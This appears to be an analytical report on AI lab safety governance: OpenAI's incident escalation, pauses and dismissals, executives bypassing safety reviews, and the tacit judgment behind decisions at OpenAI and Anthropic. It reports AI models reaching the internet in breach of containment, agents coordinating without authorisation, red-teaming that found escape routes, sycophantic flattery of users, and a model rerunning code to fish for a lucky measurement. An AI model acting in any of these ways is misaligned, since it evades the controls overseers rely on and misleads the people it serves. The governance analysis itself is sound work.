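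| Escalation | Notify the "appropriate" internal teams | A set route for whatever monitors or employees notice |
| Responsibility | Response teams investigate and contain | A more specific statement of which teams must take part, including security and safety staff |
| Authority | Not described | Decision rights over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and restarting |

OpenAI's examples of behaviour that might require escalation include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff had seen both by the end of June. The company also listed the decisions that somebody must own but did not say who would own each one.

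Some of the changes came before the technical report. OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, and set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, likely violations of critical security boundaries now go to the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity. This rule would make pausing the default, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

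In September OpenAI introduced a process for public disclosure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports of six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The process is voluntary and covers only what OpenAI publishes, so an employee who wanted to stop a test would need a different route.

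Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also improve some things internally. Fried and Sabin noted that many security experts thought basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the two months after the incident. It announced the first pause, which lasted two weeks, on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, where the Preparedness Framework called for a halt. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically",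 though the incident had shown how urgent they were. If that is right, the written rule worked roughly as intended in the August pause.

OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company imposed it after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The commitment in the Preparedness Framework depends on a model's capabilities, but this pause was a response to a model's actions, so it may have been based more on the judgment of the people in charge than on that rule. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

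On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI also announced that it was delaying the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was weighing this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

A model reached the internet again a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, so the safeguards had not yet fixed the technical problem. When a team saw forbidden internet access in May, testing continued, but after the same kind of event in September, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days. By then the company was also under investigation and in the news, so it is hard to know how much of this change in response came from the new procedures and how much from the attention.

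OpenAI then announced in October that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It had also used its strongest models to attack the new containment. They found weaknesses including new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

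The rules that OpenAI published on 18 November require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

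The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35 seconds. In June the test kept running because the people on call judged that it could, and a faster switch would not have changed their minds. With an automatic stop, nobody has to make that judgment for the one event it covers, as long as the monitor detects it. It is harder to write a rule for a message board on an internal server, because software agents have legitimate reasons to share files. Somebody will still have to decide whether a case like that is serious, using the definitions OpenAI promised in August.

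### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day the second pause ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager who had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

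OpenAI said at the time that the safety team members it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

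Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They argued that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They complained that conduct the company had treated as normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, and that remaining staff could only guess what was allowed.

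Their accounts are quite different. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In his defence, the letter states that the investigation needed close contact with outsiders to build trust, and that he made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

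By Wang's account, she had access to an executive's email for recruiting work, and the IT department failed to remove it when she said she no longer needed it. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. She says the case had nothing to do with outside organisations.

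In the letter, the three also deny leaking information for a news article about whether OpenAI's newer models were becoming harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but wrote that the company had never raised the memo with them.

OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations, but did not disclose what they were. It also did not link the firings to contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident,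 so Korbak is the only public source for that link.

The two sides partly appeal to different standards, since OpenAI refers to policies and procedures and the researchers refer mostly to norms. Both could be telling the truth about Korbak and Balesni. A company can have a clear general policy on confidential information while its staff, with their managers' knowledge, share more than the policy allows because an urgent investigation requires it. That would be the practical drift Snook described, and the question would then be whether it was fair to enforce a rule the organisation had let people stretch. It is equally possible that the policy was clear and others followed it, but these two did not. Or the policy may really have been unfinished, in which case it is hard to see how anyone could have clearly violated it.

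The public evidence is not enough to decide between these. Nobody has published the policies in force during the investigation, the dates they changed, or the messages at issue. It is also unknown whether colleagues did the same things and kept their jobs, which would be the best test of what the norms were. Wang's case depends on simpler facts, and the email logs and the requests to IT would probably be enough to settle most of it. OpenAI presumably holds nearly all of this material, but it has no obvious incentive to release it and may have legal or privacy reasons not to.

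Among the recommendations at the end of the letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This request does not depend on who was right. If the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, publishing the relevant part would do the company little harm and would answer much of the complaint.

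## When do founders and executives decide outside the documented process?

The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026 may never have asked an executive about it. Other safety disputes centre on a founder or chief executive, and critics tend to say the leader overrode the rules. That description can cover three quite different situations.

Sometimes a leader uses authority that the framework grants. OpenAI's chief executive would do this by approving a release against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Sometimes a leader bypasses a required step by ordering staff to skip it, telling them it does not apply, or misreporting its result. In other cases nobody gives an instruction, because staff guess what the leader wants and keep their objections to themselves.

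A leader who uses granted authority should leave both the advice and the decision on file, so a reviewer can compare them. If a leader bypasses the process, a reviewer may notice that a review is missing, but only if they know one was due. Deference is the hardest to find because the file will be complete and will show that everyone agreed.

### The dispute over the Deployment Safety Board

Some of the most detailed public evidence about a bypass of the documented process comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyers attacked the honesty of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and much of their evidence concerned the events that led OpenAI's directors to fire him in November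 2023.

OpenAI did not yet have a Preparedness Framework, but it ran a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its partner and investor, that reviewed models before release. This body was separate from the board of directors, which oversaw the whole organisation. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces part of the deposition of Tasha McCauley, a former director, who confirmed six incidents that contributed to the firing, three of which concerned the Deployment Safety Board.

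*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) describes the recorded testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether what Altman said was true, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

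By Murati's account, the review took place. An auditor reading the safety board's files would find that GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the proper process, and would have no reason to suspect that the chief executive had said the model could skip it. The review happened because Murati, a senior executive, doubted what her boss told her and knew which colleague to ask. An engineer several levels down who heard the same thing would probably have gone ahead without the review.

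A leader who says a rule does not apply can avoid it without arguing with the reviewers or changing the rule. Bad faith is also hard to prove afterwards, since someone who had misunderstood a lawyer's advice would say the same thing. Murati's testimony is better evidence that Altman's statement was wrong than that he knew it was wrong.

Other witnesses repeated the allegation, but not all of them knew of it independently, and most of this evidence originally came from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo with a section accusing Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, every screenshot in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.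 McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots too.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the stronger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. This conflicts with Murati's testimony, but Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume it was true. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, a principle that is sound whether or not Molo's claim is true.

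### India and the three enhancements

In another incident, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 to the public in India through its search engine, Bing, before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about the launch. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

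Her argument about habit resembles Vaughan's account of the space shuttle. Skipping a review for a low-risk model will usually do no harm, and people may then come to see the review as optional. A single early launch doesn't establish a pattern, though, and a company could reasonably exempt low-risk releases if it did so in advance and in writing.

If the review was compulsory, the launch was a breach, but the testimony does not show that Altman ordered it. Microsoft released the model, and McCauley complained that Altman had not told the directors. Some coverage obscures this distinction. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* connects Altman's statement about the legal department to the launch in India, whereas McCauley treated the two as separate incidents in her deposition.

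*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes the remaining incident. It says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Even if OpenAI held back the other two until someone reviewed them, the directors would still have wrongly believed that the safety board had already approved them.

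McCauley also cited Altman's failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern". It is unclear whether any written rule required Altman to tell them. If none did, he acted within his authority, and the rules were partly at fault.

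### How the witnesses and OpenAI saw it

Murati worried mainly about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her. She called her criticism "completely management related" and did not present herself as a safety whistleblower.

Her testimony is therefore less dramatic than some headlines, but it is still relevant to safety. At OpenAI, the chief technology officer relied on the chief executive to report what the lawyers had decided, and the directors relied on the chief executive to report what the safety board had approved. If those reports were unreliable, neither the officer nor the directors could do their part of the process properly, even if nobody wanted to release a dangerous model.

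KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom quotes Altman as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the Board". He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings and acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". When Musk's lawyer raised the accusation that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying", Altman said he was not aware of it in those words. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

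OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, the director who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, to testify. He said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his testimony is evidence about OpenAI since then, but it is little evidence about what Altman told Murati in 2023.

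The verdict did not settle any of this, because the jury found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The claims were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so even a verdict on the merits might not have included a finding on who said what about GPT-4 Turbo.

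### Why staff and directors give way

The firing is a good test of how much formal authority matters in practice. The directors used their power to remove Altman as chief executive. Employees protested, and he was back five days later, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). McCauley and Toner left the board.

Some of the people who gave way and supported Altman's return plainly did not trust his judgment. Murati, who thought he had misled her, pressed for his return because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had recommended dismissing him, then withdrew his support for the firing because, as Heath quotes him, "I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Rosie Campbell signed the staff letter asking for Altman's reinstatement. She testified that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which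 she expected to care even less about safety.

All three had concluded that the company could not survive without him, or could not survive in a form they wanted. A leader in that position can win an argument even with people who think poorly of him, because they expect that defeating him would do more harm than giving in. The same reasoning could affect smaller decisions. Someone who objects to a release may ask whether the objection is worth a confrontation with the person the company depends on.

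Employees also had a financial reason to save the company. During the crisis, one executive estimated that buying out employees' shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the shares Sutskever already owned outright. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his, which may be true. But for most employees that week, saving the company and protecting their shares required the same action, so nobody can tell from the outcome how much each reason mattered.

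Leaders also influence careers, including those of the people who are supposed to oversee them. In April 2023, according to Toner's deposition, Altman emailed the directors to say that one of them, Adam D'Angelo, had too large a conflict of interest and should probably leave. D'Angelo ran a company whose chatbot product used models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict disqualified a director who was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which D'Angelo's company was not doing. When Toner pointed this out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a different reason.

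D'Angelo stayed. Toner believed that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had become more active in governing the company, but a chief executive could also have honest worries about a director who runs a company that is a customer. Toner and McCauley described similar trouble over choosing new directors. The board considered several AI safety experts, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups, and the directors could not agree.

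Employees have less protection than directors. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October exposed the risks of self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this is an advocate's view, and OpenAI disputes that safety concerns played any part. Either way, staff who have to guess what is allowed have a reason to be careful.

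Sutskever's precautions show that even a co-founder and director can be this cautious. His memo contained a serious complaint about how the company handled safety reviews. He kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because, he said, he was generally worried about leaks. The memo became public largely because Musk sued.

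People also defer to colleagues, as the critics did. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to verify another of the memo's allegations and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Trusting a capable colleague is normal and saves a lot of time, but it means that one person's account can pass through several senior people unchecked.

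Uncertainty about the science makes this worse, because it is harder to stand up to a chief executive with a feeling that something is wrong than with a failed test. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Founders as their own check

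Founders have additional authority because they often designed the checks on themselves. *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) describes an email that Altman sent Musk in October 2015, when they were planning OpenAI. Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releases. He suggested himself and Musk as its first two members, with up to three others joining over the following year.

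Requiring a second approval is useful when it comes from a different person. The two founders might have checked each other for a while, and they later disagreed about nearly everything. But for its first months, the board would have had no member from outside the group that wanted to build the technology.

By 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk wanted total control, at least at first, of a proposed for-profit company. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk reportedly said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman said he was "extremely uncomfortable", because they had started OpenAI partly so that advanced AI would not be "under the control of any one person". The other founders refused to give Musk total control.

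Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been content with a for-profit company when he expected to control it.

Staff sometimes objected openly. When Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, he told a company-wide meeting about his plans for AI elsewhere. Josh Achiam, an employee, thought Musk was proposing to race towards advanced AI and said so there. According to Achiam, Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". It came from Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

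The story suggests that colleagues can make dissent easier by rewarding it. Dissent was also easier here because Musk was on his way out and would have had little say over Achiam's career. Achiam told the story as a witness for OpenAI, in which he holds a stake worth more than $50 million.

This trial produced much less evidence about Musk's own AI company, xAI. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports his admission that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. His admission raises the question of how much xAI's safety documents influence its decisions if the founder with the most power there is unfamiliar with those documents, but it does not show that he overrode anyone. Under cross-examination, Rosie Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, in what she called her "speculative opinion".

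### When a leader is stricter than the text

Founders and executives can also use this informal authority to make a lab more careful. Murati did so on a small scale when she sent GPT-4 Turbo for review after the chief executive had told her the review was unnecessary.

Amodei made a much larger decision outside the documented process. On 30 November 2026, in the essay that also described Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company delayed it to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

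The delay seems to fall within the chief executive's authority under Anthropic's policy, but he presented it as voluntary. Thresholds and incident plans set out what a lab should do after a test result or an event. OpenAI's autumn pause, for example, came after a model had reached the internet. An executive who acts on a general worry can move earlier.

The drawback is that outsiders have little to check such a decision against. A reviewer would need the original training schedule to confirm that the training run had been postponed, and would need to know what had to improve before January to judge whether the delay had served its purpose. Amodei could also end the delay early without breaking a rule, as he could with the pause on releases.

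### The argument for letting one person decide

There is a serious case for concentrating authority in a chief executive. Decisions about a running model may have to be made quickly, and a committee can be slow. Having one named decision-maker also makes it clear whom to blame, whereas a group can share responsibility so widely that nobody is held accountable.

OpenAI's hacking test supports part of the argument about speed, since a person clearly responsible for stopping it might have acted sooner. But executives can act quickly only once they have the information, and it usually has to pass through more people to reach them.

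Powerful executives can also be slow to decide. Murati complained that Altman, after his return, was slow to make decisions and sometimes avoided controversial ones, as Robertson and colleagues reported from the trial. Labs also need speed much more when stopping something than when releasing it. A test that has escaped its limits may do damage within minutes, but a new product can normally wait for its review. Speed is therefore a good reason to let several people halt a test, but not to let one person waive a check before release.

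Leaders are accountable only if someone can find out what they decided and act on it. OpenAI's directors had trouble with both. McCauley testified that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and when they did act, they could not make their decision last.

The directors were partly responsible for that. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and Murati, who shared many of the directors' complaints, said they had not followed "a process that could be trusted" or been transparent about the firing. They asked employees to accept the removal of a popular chief executive on evidence they had gathered in secret and mostly did not share. The secrecy may have been necessary to reach a vote, but it is probably also why they lost the argument afterwards.

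OpenAI's current board has strong powers on paper, but so did the 2023 board. The two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested are better evidence that the board can check executives. Still, a committee can only question decisions it hears about, and the directors learned of the exchange between Altman and Murati over GPT-4 Turbo only because she had kept screenshots.

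## How much rests on expert judgment that is never written down?

Murati's screenshots were useful evidence because the argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about what somebody had said. Other safety decisions depend on unstated judgments, such as an experienced tester's feeling that a model is behaving oddly, or a researcher's confidence that the model could not do a colleague's job. These people may be right without being able to explain why.

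### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit judgment is expert judgment that its holder cannot fully put into words or reduce to a rule. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands of strangers, but they usually cannot say how.

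In the early 1970s, the sociologist of science Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Physicists had published the design, but nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had one.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins pointed out that knowledge stays unwritten for different reasons. Sometimes people keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it, and they could write it down if asked the right question. Other knowledge comes only from working for a long time among people who have it, and a document is unlikely to replace that.

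Nuclear weapons design is perhaps the closest parallel to AI safety work. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, describes designers who had decades of test data and very powerful computers. Their programs simplified the physics, so they still had to judge whether a new design was close enough to the tested ones for a program's prediction to hold. They learned to do this over years by working beside older colleagues and comparing their own predictions with real explosions. Their confidence in a weapon therefore rested partly on experience that was not recorded in any drawing or report.

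MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, the world could lose part of its ability to build the bomb, even if every document survived. They noted that the Soviet Union and Britain both had detailed information from the American project, but each took longer to build its first bomb than the Americans had. Shortages of money and materials probably slowed them too.

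Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, an overconfident weapons designer could discover the mistake at the next test. People who judge whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe seldom get feedback that quickly.

### Where judgment enters

The frameworks leave the final decision to somebody's judgment, but by then experts have already made many smaller judgments, starting with the choice of tests.

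For *Between Rigor and Reality* (November 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method). Four worked in industry and one in academia. The industry participants said that the evaluations their companies used for real decisions relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and did not include published benchmarks. One of them described this as "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts". Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark, and the others had no plans to.

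The five also disagreed about what to do when experts disagree. One had built a mental health benchmark and found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, so he held repeated training sessions and group discussions to bring their answers closer. Another thought the disagreement was informative, because people in different parts of the world have different ideas of what counts as a stereotype, and wanted benchmarks to include the whole range of views.

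Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, cannot represent the industry, and their benchmarks covered subjects like bias and toxicity, not catastrophic risk. But if their experience is typical, outsiders don't see the tests that matter most to companies, and staff keep adjusting those tests.

Experts also decide what score should cause alarm. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, describes a trial in which PhD-level scientists used the model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. It explained in one sentence that the new figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in practice.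 The scientists averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the result, but readers cannot tell what the experts said or whether they agreed.

Testers must then decide whether they have tried hard enough to find out what a model can do. One of Anthropic's tests measured how much a model could speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Someone had to think of trying a different scaffold and decide when to stop trying others.

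Interpreting unexpected results also takes judgment. In the virus trial, people using Opus 4.6 scored lower than people in an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic noted that the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, which may or may not explain the difference. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 at diagnosing real faults in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic suggested that the score might be misleading, because its "qualitative sense" was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for such work.

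In that case, Anthropic trusted an impression over a score. The impression was also more cautious, because it implied a more capable model. OpenAI had trusted the scores in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had passed its checks.

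OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks" and acknowledged that they involved "judgment and taste".

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

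OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem with the model's behaviour was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

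The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then tested it partly by checking whether users liked it. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test. The automated tests did not have this problem, but they were too narrow to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates.

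The case for listening to OpenAI's testers is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. A post on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, pointed out that weird models are common during development and that it can be very hard to find what is wrong with one. It added, "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!"

OpenAI should have weighed the testers' feeling according to how often they had it. If they felt that way about half of all updates and most of those turned out fine, OpenAI had some reason to discount it, but if they rarely felt that way, OpenAI should probably have stopped the launch. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone keeping count, so the decision-makers may not have known how often it happened.

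OpenAI's process at the time did not treat the testers' doubts as a reason to block a launch, so the company was free to overrule them. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that staff concerns may count for more now, although it is unclear how much the researchers' concerns in that case came from impressions and how much from measurements.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. The model had already passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so the tests were no longer useful, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

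Anthropic asked whether three months of improvements to the tools around the model had a more than 50% chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that "0 of 16" participants believed the model could reach the threshold.

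Anthropic was open about how shaky this was. It said the model was in a "gray zone" and that its case was weaker than for any previous model, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as a precaution. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, did not expect the model to be dangerous but still called the evidence "flimsy" and saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

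METR reviewed the argument in March and April 2026 with access to the survey questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the risk was very low.

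METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced respondents. Anthropic had named the threshold's safety level in the title and told staff that their answers would be a main input to the ruling. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, and METR pointed out that these people might have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. Based on summaries of the exchanges, METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong. But one of the five never gave an answer below the threshold, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

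METR was also sceptical that people can judge these things about their own work, because of an earlier experiment. It had found in 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The survey was poor evidence, but METR could find most of its faults only because Anthropic had written down the questions and possible answers and shared them.

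The survey mattered less in April, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had changed the threshold to a model that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. One of 18 people surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it did not talk to them. About the same share of staff gave a worrying first answer in both surveys, so the difference between none of 16 in the earlier survey and five of 18 in this one comes almost entirely from the follow-up conversations.

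The main reason for the April ruling was that staff had used the model heavily and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic called this "a qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer", who had talked to employees and observed their work. The company considered the judgment well informed but conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". The judgment was tacit in almost exactly Polanyi's sense, and Anthropic used it to decide whether the model had crossed one of its most serious thresholds.

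Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes to convey the officer's intuition. In one, the model had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. Most readers would agree that a good researcher doesn't do this. But Anthropic chose the examples, and readers can't tell from a list of failures how often the model succeeds.

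Anthropic gave readers less evidence in September. It again said that daily use by staff was the most significant factor in its ruling on Mythos 5.1, but it reported no new survey and described the model's weaknesses without quoting examples. It did not rerun the old automated tests because recent models had passed so many of them. It published results from the newer fault-diagnosis test and compared the model's overall ability with past trends, but left many of its measures of research speed out of the public report. It was less confident than in earlier reports, partly because it saw early signs that AI might be speeding up its research.

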